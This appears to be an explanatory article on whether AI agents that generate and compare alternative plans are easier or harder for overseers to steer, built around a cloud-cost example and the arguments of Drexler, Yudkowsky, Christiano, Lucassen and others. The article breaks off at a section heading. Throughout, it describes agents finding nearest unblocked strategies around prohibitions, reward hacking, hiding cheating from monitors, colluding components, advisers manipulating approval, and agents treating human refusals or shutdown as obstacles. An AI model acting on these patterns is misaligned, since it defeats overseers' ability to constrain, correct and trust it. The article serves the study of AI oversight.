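# Whether considering alternative plans makes AI agents easier or harder to steer

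## How agents compare plans, and what steering them means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. It decides what to do, calls software tools, reads the results and decides again. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text, including commands. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the same agent can arrive at different plans for the same task. Many agents now deliberately generate several candidate plans, compare them and act on one. Developers do this mainly because it raises success rates, but it also affects how far people can direct what an agent does, and researchers disagree about whether that effect is good or bad.

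Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud computing bill by 20% without switching off backups. The agent comes up with three plans: resize machines that sit idle for most of the day, move old archives to cheaper storage, or keep each backup for only one day. The overseer, meaning the person or system entitled to choose, constrain, correct or stop the agent, may well have a view on which of the first two is better. Smaller machines can slow the service at busy hours, and cheap archive storage is often slow to read, which matters if auditors are about to ask for old records. Listing the plans lets the overseer make that choice, whereas an agent that worked out only one plan would have made it before anyone noticed there was a choice. But the list also includes a plan that follows the wording of the instruction and defeats its purpose. Under the one-day plan, backups stay switched on,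 but if someone damages a file on Monday and discovers it on Thursday, no good copy remains.

### Proposing, scoring, choosing and executing

In a planning system, a proposer generates candidate plans, a scorer ranks them, a person or program chooses one, and an executor carries it out. The scorer can be a suite of automatic tests, a trained model or a person. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) treats scoring and choosing together as "selection". Separating them helps with questions of control, because a company can let a model rank the three savings plans and still leave the decision to an engineer.

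The scorer matters because it rarely measures exactly what the overseer wants. A scorer for the cloud task might add up the monthly savings and check that the backup service is running. The one-day plan does well on that proxy score, even though its true value to the company is poor.

One system can fill several of these roles. Eric Drexler's "open agency" proposal would divide planning, criticism and action among different systems, but he stresses that a very capable model could take any role, or all of them. The essay *paying the corrigibility tax* sketches a planning system in which a human could replace any component, including the one that scores outcomes.

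The executor may not follow the chosen plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans, then gave the plans to a standard step-by-step agent. A rule-based checker counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out the planned steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three of the four benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the tasks. On the fourth, a web-browsing test, between 42% and 68% were. Long plans were followed least often. When the researchers used executors that enforce the plan's structure, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. An overseer who approves a plan therefore also needs some assurance that the executor will follow it.

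System design also determines whether there is a whole plan to approve. Nowaczyk contrasts agents that alternate between a thought and an action with agents that draft the complete plan before calling any tool. A supervisor can check a complete plan, estimate its cost and reject it before the agent acts, but can only judge an alternating agent's actions one at a time.

### Four ways of considering alternatives

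The simplest method is best-of-n, which generates n candidates independently, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts the outcome away from what the proposer would ordinarily produce. The strength of the shift, which researchers call selection pressure, grows with n, and a short formula bounds it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that a larger n improves the final answer only if the candidates differ enough and the selector is reliable. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a set of 180 agent runs from tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed. A language model scored the runs from 0 to 1 and gave 139 of them a score between 0.45 and 0.55. When scores are that close, small errors can decide which candidate wins.

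Designers can apply best-of-n to whole attempts or to single steps. The choice matters for an overseer because comparing whole attempts means running each one to the end in its own copy of the environment, which is possible on a benchmark but not on a company's only set of backups. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested the stepwise version, in which one model proposes four or eight actions at each turn, a second model picks the one it judges most likely to make progress, and only that action runs. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the success rate of the larger of two proposers rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates, but was 76.7% with eight. The smaller model's rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. The method used between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model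 generates. Part of the gain probably comes from the selectors, which were stronger models than the proposers.

Bhandari and colleagues also used a language model to judge the agents' conduct in runs on 36 of the harder tasks. With the larger proposer, the share of runs that ignored instructions fell from 17% to 8% when there were four candidates, but the fall with eight was too small to distinguish from chance. With the smaller proposer, the share fell from 36% to 20% with eight candidates. This is modest evidence that comparing actions can help agents follow instructions. However, the judge was a version of one of the two selectors, so it may have favored actions that a closely related model had picked.

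In tree search, a system proposes several first steps, scores the partial plans, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. It can return to an earlier point when a branch fails. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a single language model both proposes and scores the steps. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 suggested possible next equations from each position, rated each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible, and kept the best five. It solved 74% of 100 hard games with this method, compared with 4% when it wrote out one line of reasoning per game. About 60% of those single lines had already failed after the first equation, and a system that cannot backtrack cannot recover from such a mistake. For crosswords, the researchers used a variant that follows the most promising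 branch until the model judges it hopeless, then returns to the parent position and tries another.

An agent doing arithmetic can easily go back to an earlier step, but one that acts on real systems would have to restore their earlier state, which Bhandari and colleagues note is often impractical. At every branch, the system in *paying the corrigibility tax* can either execute an action and observe what happens or have a model of the world predict the result. Execution gives better information, but the action may be irreversible. An agent exploring the cloud problem could simulate a shorter backup schedule at no risk, but if it tried the schedule out, the old backups would be gone by the time it considered the next branch.

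Many models also weigh options inside one long chain of reasoning, with no separate proposer or scorer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 written reasoning traces from five models into small steps and labelled how the steps relate, with labels for planning, checking, doubt and abandoning one plan for another. Models trained to reason at length checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and finished answers about six times. The traces came from mathematics, science and debate questions, so they show how models deliberate, not how agents behave. An overseer reading such a trace might find the one-day backup plan somewhere in the middle, either adopted or dropped, but nothing in the format makes the model pause there and ask.

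Some deliberation never appears in a model's written output. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a small model that repeats an internal calculation many times before it produces text. The researchers tracked the probability the model assigned to each answer of a multiple-choice question during this calculation. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer and then abandoned it. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model's design is unusual and it compared answers, not plans, but the result shows that a system can compare options without writing them down for anyone to inspect.

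The remaining method is to make a new plan after a failure. The agent commits to one plan and looks for another only when something goes wrong, which is why the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) classifies this method separately from search. The web-browsing agent in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) receives the history of its failed attempt and decides whether to start over or continue from the last action that worked. In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent turns the feedback on a failed attempt into a written lesson, stores it in memory, and reads it before the next try. This raised success on simulated household tasks by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds.

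Constraints are especially at risk during replanning, because the step that failed may itself be a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it and finds the scanner out of service. It can look for another scanner or upload the file unscanned. The upload succeeds either way, so a score based only on the upload would not distinguish the two plans.

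### Four tests of steerability

Steerability is how reliably an overseer's choices, constraints, corrections and stop orders determine what the agent does. The cloud example includes something measurable to test each of these four.

One sense of steering an agent is getting it to take the plan its overseer would have picked. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) offers a way to measure this for text rewriting. It uses the distance between what the user intended and what the model produced, along several dimensions at once, so an unrequested change counts against the model just as a missed request does. By that standard, an agent that saves 20% by moving the archives still falls short if the engineer would have resized the machines.

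A steerable agent also keeps to the spirit of its constraints, which the one-day plan does not. Steerability also includes corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, ties corrigibility to changes that people request through designated channels, and warns that an agent that has only partly learned its goal can have a reason to avoid further changes to that goal. If the engineer writes halfway through the task that the archives must stay where they are until the audit is over, a steerable agent drops its plan to move them and does not look for another way to do it.

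Finally, the agent should stop when told, which involves more than one requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes shutting down on request from not trying to prevent the request, and treats honesty and maintaining safety measures as further requirements. An agent that would stop as soon as the engineer asked, but keeps its progress reports so vague that the engineer never sees a reason to ask, meets only part of this standard.

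An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others because they call on different abilities. It might stop instantly on command but have already deleted a month of backups. It might respect every constraint it received at the start but ignore one that arrived later. The hardest abilities to combine are persisting through technical failures and accepting refusals from the overseer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, requires an agent to work around a broken tool if a safe substitute exists. For example, if the command for forwarding an email fails, the agent should read the message and send it as a new one. It should halt and report the problem only when there is no safe substitute. A refusal from the overseer can look much the same to the agent, since both make a step it wanted to take unavailable. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) identifies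 the danger as an agent that regards human intervention as another obstacle to overcome. Training that makes agents more resourceful could increase this danger unless it also teaches them to distinguish refusals from technical failures.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal result in the same direction. It considers agents that maximize a single running total of reward, in a standard mathematical model of acting under incomplete information. Shutdown yields zero reward from then on, so an agent that expects to earn reward by continuing loses it by stopping. The paper proves that no single reward of this kind can satisfy all five of the corrigibility criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 across the whole class of situations it studies. It proposes giving the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent uses the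 task reward only to choose among options the safety rewards have not ruled out. The theorem covers idealized maximizers, which language-model agents may not closely resemble. Still, it is a reason not to expect one well-chosen score to deliver all four kinds of steerability.

### Three positions and six questions

Drexler argues that considering alternatives makes agents easier to steer, because independent critics and people can compare plans and discard most of them before any are carried out. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that searching makes agents harder to steer, because when a plan is prohibited, the search tends to lead to the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. *paying the corrigibility tax* illustrates the third view, that the result depends on who chooses and how hard the system optimizes,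 and that the restrictions that keep such a system under control also make it less capable.

All three camps can accept the cloud example as it stands. They part over six questions of fact.

1. What does selection do to an imperfect scorer? Choosing among more candidates may find better plans, or it may find the plans whose scores are most misleading.
2. Does longer search find more exploits? The concern is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without achieving what the score was meant to measure.
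3. How do agents react to refusals? An agent whose plan the overseer has rejected can ask, choose an acceptable substitute, or come back with the same plan in a different form.
4. Does deliberation improve compliance? More thinking gives a model more chances to notice a constraint, and more chances to reason its way around one.
5. Are stated plans informative? Inspecting a list of options protects nobody if the agent's conduct does not follow from what it wrote.
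6. Do overseers choose well among options? The engineer has to see what is wrong with the one-day backup plan, possibly in a hurry and possibly with the agent recommending it.

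## The case that alternatives make agents easier to steer

Most of this case comes from Eric Drexler, who developed it at the University of Oxford. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that people could get what they want from very capable AI by combining many systems that each provide a bounded service, without having to build a single agent that plans and acts on its own goals. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapted the idea to language models. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that structured workflows can steer even superintelligent-level capabilities.

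Drexler argues against what he calls a unitary agent, a single system that holds the goal, works out a plan internally and carries it out. People may be unable to read the plan, and if the goal is wrong, they face a capable opponent. In his alternative, an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt. Several generative models produce different plans, independent critics compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget. Monitoring systems report on progress so that people can revise the plan. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) explicitly leaves the choice of plan to people, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems.

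He is thinking of long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and cause no trouble in driving or board games, where decisions come fast and the task is narrow. The cloud bill is a smaller job than a factory, but it is similar in that the company loses little if an engineer takes an hour to choose.

Drexler describes agents built on language models as opaque and unitary rather than as open agencies, and doubts that they are the best starting point for safe AI. An agent that writes three plans in its own reasoning, then picks one and runs it, has considered alternatives without giving anyone else a say over them. His argument covers only alternatives that are shown to someone outside the planner before anyone acts on them.

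### Changing the goal, reading the plan and refusing it

In an open agency, the goal is an input that people can change. If the engineer decides that the archives must stay where they are until the audit is over, she edits the prompt and the planners produce a new set of plans. The prompt can also include a budget limit, a rough sketch of the desired plan or an example from an earlier project. An agent with a lasting goal of its own could have a reason to resist the edit, but a model that plans on request has no such reason.

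In his 2025 essay, Drexler goes further and argues that any sensible plan includes provisions for revising it, so corrigibility comes with planning and poses no special challenge. This conclusion seems hasty, because a provision for revision helps only if the executor follows it, and the standard executor that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from its plan.

Commenters on Drexler's post objected that a system can defend a goal even if none of its parts does. One pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies have many components but are notoriously hard to redirect. Another argued that selection pressure acts on the system as a whole, for instance toward winning larger budgets, even when each component is mostly aligned with what people want. Suppose the company in the cloud example keeps whichever planning services report the largest savings and cancels the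 others. After a year, the surviving services may tend to propose plans with hidden costs, although nobody designed them to.

A third commenter replied that there is also pressure in the opposite direction, because the system keeps a record of every proposal and people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. This works for harms that someone eventually notices, but missing backups do no visible damage until somebody needs one. Drexler himself warned in 2019 that services working together could develop unintended, agent-like behavior, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. An overseer can very likely change what a planner is asked to do today, but it is less certain whether the overseer can still redirect the whole organization after years of selection.

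When one system plans and another executes, the plan has to exist outside the planner, in a form the executor can interpret. The executor will not shorten how long backups are kept unless the plan includes that step, and anyone with access to the plan can read it. Drexler adds that people may be able to interpret such plans too, "with caveats", and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. The overseer can therefore reject an obscure plan without proving that it is harmful.

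One commenter thought that a written plan is not enough in any design, and that researchers also need to examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan to check that the plan is not deceptive. Drexler's argument does depend on how often written plans leave out something important, and only experiments can establish that.

Finally, an overseer gives up little by refusing a plan when there are substitutes. Suppose the one-day backup plan would save 24% and moving the archives would save 20%. A company that rejects the one-day plan gives up four percentage points if it can move the archives instead, but the full 24% if it has to wait for someone to find another plan. An overseer with a single plan is under pressure to overlook its flaws, and a second acceptable plan removes most of that pressure. Rejection is also routine for the planners, since an open agency discards most of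 their plans.

A commenter on the same post questioned how much control an overseer gains by choosing among plans. Picking one of n plans conveys at most log₂ n bits of information about what the overseer wants. Even someone who could read four billion proposals and choose the best would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes. A proposal for an advanced task would contain thousands of bytes. The commenter suggested showing people two proposals at a time and using their feedback to produce the next two. Over the same four billion proposals, that would yield two billion bits.

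The arithmetic is right, and choosing among the engineer's three plans conveys only about 1.6 bits. Most of what she wants must therefore reach the system through the prompt, the planners' training and the critics. But a few bits can matter a great deal, since a single yes-or-no answer is enough to veto the one-day plan. She cannot, however, get a good plan by choosing if no planner proposed it.

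### Redirecting an agent that has settled on a plan

A small test in Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) suggests that it can be hard to get an agent to consider an alternative once it has settled on an approach. Developers asked a coding agent to upgrade a project built with SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit, from version 1.21.1 to version 1.22.2. This takes three upgrades in sequence, which edit some files and add or remove others. The agent usually planned to raise the version numbers in a single file, which does not work.

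The documentation had a tip that named a tool for the whole job and gave the exact command, but the agent ignored it. The developers then explained the tool's benefits more clearly, and the agent used it in one run out of five. When they added a warning that editing the file by hand would by itself cause the build to fail, the agent used the tool in all five runs.

Garry Trinder, the post's author, thinks this happens because the agent forms a plan from its training data before it reads the page. After a suggestion, the agent can still choose its original plan, but a statement that the plan will fail forces it to find a new one. The test did not measure when the plan formed, and the warning also gave the agent more information about what an upgrade involves. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the test covered one task with five runs per version.

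The result gives some support to showing an overseer alternative plans before an agent commits to one, because suggesting an alternative afterwards barely worked. But it also shows that people can redirect an agent that has only one plan if they name the plan, state why it will fail and supply a substitute. Microsoft did not test an agent that had listed several plans at the outset, so the post does not directly compare the two approaches.

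The warning also had an advantage that overseers will often lack, because the agent's plan really was going to fail. The one-day backup plan would cut the bill and leave backups switched on, so the engineer could not truthfully tell the agent that it won't work. She would have to say that she does not allow it, and an agent that drops a plan because it will fail may not as readily drop one because it is forbidden.

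### Whether one component would contain the whole problem

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, doubts that splitting AI into separate services makes the hard part of alignment any easier. He argues that either every service is too limited to matter, or one of them is capable enough to contain the whole problem of aligning a powerful system with human intentions. He addresses this objection to an "Imaginary Eric" and warns that he might be misstating Eric Drexler's actual view.

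Drexler argues that an open agency can divide work among systems without making each one less capable. A planner can know everything about cloud computing and still have no authority to change a setting. This addresses the worry that the services would be too weak to be useful, but the other half of the dilemma remains, because a very capable planner with bad goals could still be part of the system.

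Here Drexler relies on the other components. He tries to prevent untrustworthy systems from deceiving people together, rather than assuming that any one system is trustworthy. He argues that such collusion is harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, and when a single defector is enough to expose the deception. It is also harder when the systems make one-off decisions, see little of each other's actions and lack common knowledge of their situation. In 2025 he added that they should communicate through limited channels.

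He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to meet these conditions. Using different planners produces better options, and using different critics catches more mistakes. Running a fixed model with no memory of earlier jobs gives stable results and also prevents the model from forming tacit agreements with the others.

In the worst case Drexler considers, almost isolated superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and arrive at a common strategy. He answers that systems this clever would also work out that some of the others are adversarial judges, and would conclude that deception is too risky. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that the case for robust collusion rests on many implicit assumptions and that he had yet to see it made explicitly.

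This argument about incentives has no experimental support, and it applies only to systems that meet its conditions. A planner and a critic that are copies of the same model are nearly the opposite case, because they are few and share a history.

An open agency could also fail without collusion. A planner might write a proposal whose harm no critic can detect, even if every critic is honest and trying hard. Drexler would use AI of comparable ability for criticism and monitoring. Whether that is enough depends on whether flaws are easier to find than to hide, which neither Drexler nor Soares settles. The open agency's advantage is that a bad plan has to get past several reviewers before it does any damage. That makes Soares's problem less dangerous, but it still has to be solved if planners become much better at hiding flaws than critics are at finding them.

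Soares also worries that developers of less restricted systems will reach dangerous capabilities first. Running many models costs more than running one, and a reader defending Drexler's proposal guessed that it would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Drexler replies that competition mainly rewards speed in tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. People have more time for strategic decisions, he argues, and a system that can make an excellent decision could instead offer an excellent set of options. If he is right, developers could keep people in charge of large choices without falling behind, though at some extra cost.

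### Conditions for the argument to hold

This helps the engineer with her cloud bill only if the planner doesn't also choose the plan. If the agent picks a plan and starts work at once, she can only read the alternatives afterwards, when the old backups may already be gone. Even a planner with no formal authority can influence the choice by how it presents the options. To address this, Drexler proposes changing what developers optimize advice for.

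Let V be the value of the result if the engineer accepts a plan, V₀ the value if she does nothing, and p the probability that she accepts. An adviser optimized for results will maximize

pV + (1 − p)V₀.

Whenever V is greater than V₀, the adviser can raise this total by raising p, for example by playing down the plan's drawbacks. An adviser optimized for results given that she accepts will maximize V alone. That objective doesn't include p, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating her.

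Drexler acknowledges that competition may still favor advisers that tell people what they want to hear. A company could also bring p back by accident if it trained its planner on which proposals engineers had approved. The method also doesn't correct a bad measure of V, so if V is only a proxy score, an adviser with no incentive to manipulate anyone may still recommend the one-day plan. Drexler accepts that avoiding such plans depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

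The candidates must also differ in ways that matter to the overseer. Resizing machines, moving archives and shortening backups are three approaches with different risks. If the planner had instead offered to keep backups for 24, 36 or 48 hours, the engineer would have had three plans with nearly the same problem. Sampling one model several times can easily produce a list like this. Drexler regards diversity among systems as essential to independent checks, and notes an opposing argument that very capable agents with the same knowledge and objectives would become effectively equivalent. Critics need to differ too, because reviewers who share a blind spot will all miss the same flaw.

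The descriptions of the plans must also be accurate. "Optimize backup storage" and "delete every backup older than 24 hours" could refer to the same plan, but only the second would alarm anyone. The company can reduce this risk by requiring plans to list the exact settings that the executor will apply, so that the engineer approves the instructions themselves. But a list of settings doesn't include their consequences, such as a file damaged on Monday being unrecoverable on Thursday. To foresee those, she also needs an honest and competent forecast from the planner or a critic.

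Lastly, the overseer has to tell good plans from bad ones, which user studies can test. Drexler expects AI to help with this too. Systems trained to predict human approval could drop options that people would plainly reject. Others could ask the engineer about her priorities and report each plan's risks and possible perverse consequences. He suggests that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make a gut choice. That is reasonable if the critics have already removed the one-day plan, but if they missed it, a menu sorted by savings will list it first, and a hurried engineer may well choose it.

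## The case that searching for alternatives makes agents harder to steer

Suppose the engineer notices the one-day backup plan and adds a rule that the agent must keep every backup for at least two days. A two-day plan might save 23%, almost as much as the one-day plan and more than the 20% from moving the archives, so an agent that ranks plans by savings will now propose it. If she raises the minimum to a month, the agent can back up less often or leave out the largest database. Each of these plans satisfies her rules but leaves the company nearly as exposed as the one-day plan would.

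In an Arbital entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such a plan a nearest unblocked strategy and argues that prohibitions tend to produce them. If an agent's criterion ranks plan X highest and a programmer adds a penalty to exclude X, the next-best plan may well be X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty. Whatever made X score well usually makes similar plans score well too.

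A prohibition works only if it excludes every bad plan that scores higher than the best acceptable one. In the cloud example, those are the harmful plans that save more than 20%. A more capable search will find more of them, but it may also find a better acceptable plan, which would leave fewer bad plans to exclude. The argument is therefore strongest when the harm itself produces the high score, as when the agent saves money by skimping on backups.

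### Patching an AI that maximizes happiness

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined by the states of people's brains. For the sake of argument, he assumes the programmers see its plans in time and can edit its goal.

At first, the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, and it can now conceive of giving people heroin. They subtract 100 points whenever it does so. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give them cocaine instead, so the programmers penalize the other prohibited drugs as well. It gets smarter again and plans to research a new drug that isn't on any list. With some effort, the programmers define a category that covers forcing any psychoactive drug on people.

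The AI's next few plans need no new abilities. It plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, and when the programmers extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans to do it. The programmers then penalize involuntary administration by anyone, except in legitimate psychiatric care, so the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But the AI keeps getting smarter, until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. It then discovers that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and look after the twitching bodies.

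Let Uᵢ be the AI's goal in round i and Xᵢ the best plan it can find. The programmers subtract a penalty Pᵢ, so that Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ, and the AI settles on an acceptable plan. But that plan is only the best under Uᵢ₊₁ among the options the AI has so far. When its options expand, the new best plan, Xᵢ₊₁, is Xᵢ with the smallest change that avoids Pᵢ. Good behavior after a penalty is added is therefore weak evidence that the penalty covers everything it should.

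The programmers succeed whenever they can still read the plan and change the goal. Yudkowsky concedes that the story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and never deceived them, but he would not want to rely on this. Drexler's open agency also relies on reviewing plans before they are carried out. He and Yudkowsky could agree about which plans a search will find and still disagree about whether reviewers will keep catching the bad ones.

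### When a prohibition is enough

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The agent chooses plans for their consequences, or runs some other search in which the criterion that favored X can also favor a substitute.
- The domain is rich, meaning that the plans close to X are too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
- The agent has no complete specification of what the overseer values in that domain.

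Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, so a programmer who penalizes playing in the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them does almost the same job. Chess is rich, and human players cannot say exactly which moves are good, but winning is defined exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's standard for good play. Even so, Yudkowsky imagines a weak early program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers banned that move, the program might move its queen to the left edge instead.

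The cloud job is much less tidy than either game. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with the word "poisonous", which seems simple to people but describes an extremely complicated set of molecules. He doubts that a few patches or a set of labelled examples could convey the boundary of such a set. If they could, the overseer would only need to tell the agent to do X, but not in any low-value way.

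Language models make this less certain. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), points out that training on human text plausibly gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. A current model can probably explain why one-day backups defeat the purpose of backups. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. A scorer that only adds up savings also doesn't use what the planner understands. But an overseer can now convey much more in a sentence than a programmer could by adding penalties to a formula.

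As a real case of the pattern, Yudkowsky cites businesses that respond to a new law by adopting a practice that barely complies with it. An early example in AI is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as its tenders, and these could trade places with damaged ships from the front line. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 so that the exchange took longer. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

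### Alternatives to adding another penalty

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Michael Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model based on evolutionary selection to analyze a related problem in training. If a developer penalizes the cheating that a monitor detects, the closest unblocked behavior may be the same cheating in a form that the monitor is more likely to miss. In the model, training favors concealment when it reduces the agent's reward by less than the penalty it avoids and still earns more reward than honest work. When the agent is confident that it can solve the task, the penalty can restore honest effort. Nobody has tested these conditions in language model training.

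Hochberg finds that removing the reward for cheating, whether or not it is detected, does not favor concealment. The engineer could do something similar by leaving backup costs out of the savings score. The one-day plan, the two-day plan and every other way of skimping on backups would then earn nothing, so she would not have to anticipate each one. She would still have to realize that backups were the weak point, and Hochberg notes that developers tend to fix only the flaws their monitors reveal.

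Yudkowsky recommends listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not do. An agent that may only resize machines and move archives cannot skimp on backups, but it also cannot use a better plan that nobody thought to allow. Carlsmith also emphasizes restricting an AI's options from outside. He considers nearest unblocked strategies most worrying when an AI has very many routes to its goal, because closing some leaves many others open.

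Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid them by doing nothing useful, which *RLVP* (2026) calls an "inaction trap". The paper recommends keeping the reward for completing the task as the main learning signal, and rewarding compliant actions as well as penalizing violations.

### Training a planner on plans that look acceptable

A developer who wants a planner to propose acceptable plans has to train it on someone's judgment of plans. If she rewards whatever seems likely to succeed, she will get effective plans that nobody wants to carry out. If she rewards only plans that reviewers would approve, the planner can also earn the reward by making a bad plan look good. When a reviewer refuses a plan, the nearest unblocked strategy may be the same plan with a better description. For example, the planner might resubmit the one-day plan as a proposal to "match backup retention to typical recovery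 needs". Comparing more plans makes the problem worse, because choosing the top-rated plan from a large batch tends to favor plans that the reviewer has overrated.

One suggestion in an online discussion of this dilemma was that people could reject unpleasant plans until they found one they liked. That works only when a plan's description reveals the problem. Another suggestion was to measure manipulation by whether seeing a plan would change how favorably the operator is likely to view later plans. This might catch a planner that gradually wears down an engineer's caution, but it would also flag an honest report that backups are more expensive than she thought, since that could reasonably change her view of later proposals too.

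### Agents that reconsider their constraints

In these examples, the agent works around a constraint but leaves it in place. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* (James Lucassen, 2024) describes how an agent might come to question the constraint itself. Lucassen calls the underlying ability "stepping back", which means abandoning an approach that no longer looks promising and returning to a higher-level goal to choose a different approach. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, does this when its tree search leaves one line of play for a better one.

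Lucassen's argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks require stepping back at the right times. An agent that never did it would follow its first idea indefinitely, and one that did it constantly would make little progress on anything.
2. The ability will probably generalize widely, because agents practice it in every kind of task. Within half a minute, a person can give up on a proof, go for a snack, and stop groping for the light switch to fetch a flashlight.
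3. The most efficient habit is to step back exactly when doing so would change what the agent does next. Some agents behave well only because they have not examined their values closely. For them, "do what the humans tell you" is a goal that would change on reflection, so an efficient agent would tend to reconsider it.
4. Once it did, the agent would become misaligned.

In the cloud example, the agent might find that it lacks permission to move the archives and that another team has locked the machines. After each obstacle, it returns to the 20% target and looks for another approach. After enough failures, it may go up another level and ask why the backups have to stay on.

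Lucassen is quite unsure about the argument, partly because all four steps have to hold. He also notes that people readily step back from small tasks but can spend years on projects that no longer serve their purpose. A commenter replied that most people's life plans are fairly easy and seldom fail outright, so they have little occasion to question them. Developers want AI to do difficult work, which often fails, and those failures would give an agent many more reasons to reconsider its higher-level goals. Lucassen agreed that this significantly weakened the comparison. He had planned to answer that setbacks in his own alignment research had never made him question whether to do it, but then realized that they had.

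He proposed letting an agent step back within a task but preventing it from reconsidering its basic goals. An agent that failed more often would try to reconsider those goals more often, which he thought manageable unless it put ever more effort into getting around the block. He suggested training agents to recover quickly from recent mistakes but not from much earlier ones, and restarting them when they get stuck. The commenter objected that an agent unable to notice old mistakes would be only moderately good at solving problems. That is a real drawback, since noticing that a plan was wrong from the start is one of the main benefits of considering alternatives.

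Lucassen also proposed testing whether a model can get around such blocks. In one example, a model has to find the prime factors of 20, but a filter stops it from writing the number 10, which it needs as an intermediate step. A model that writes the word "ten" instead has found a nearest unblocked strategy within its own reasoning.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), found that larger and more capable language models of that period stepped back more and had less stable preferences. It treats both as risk factors for a problem that future models may have. A later essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, raises the same concern about a hypothetical assistant that thinks at length about complex problems, and suggests that experiments on current models could address some of the questions.

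### Agents guided by approval

In the comments on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning but thought it counted against one way of building AI, in which a system maximizes an explicit goal and programmers add ad hoc penalties for bad solutions. He considered that design "totally doomed" for many reasons and expected reasonable people to work on others. He argued that if nobody can explicitly define what they want, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition.

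Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Christiano's alternative, an agent that takes the actions it expects its overseer to approve of. The overseer doesn't have to list forbidden plans, because the agent would expect her to disapprove of the two-day plan for the same reasons as the one-day plan.

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano really disagreed about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and he expected approval-directed agents to do so too once someone worked out the design in more detail. An agent that searches widely for the plan with the highest predicted approval could find one that exploits an error in the prediction. Some defenders of Christiano's approach reply that the agent should act on its predictions without searching for whatever maximizes them, and that it would then fail more gracefully.

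A language model that writes a single plan isn't obviously maximizing anything, but if a developer adds best-of-n, the whole system generates several plans and picks the one with the highest score. With three candidates, it searches very little of the space that worries Yudkowsky, but with thousands of candidates or a long tree search, it comes closer to the kind of agent he describes, even if the score is a prediction of human approval.

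### Learning the rule behind the patches

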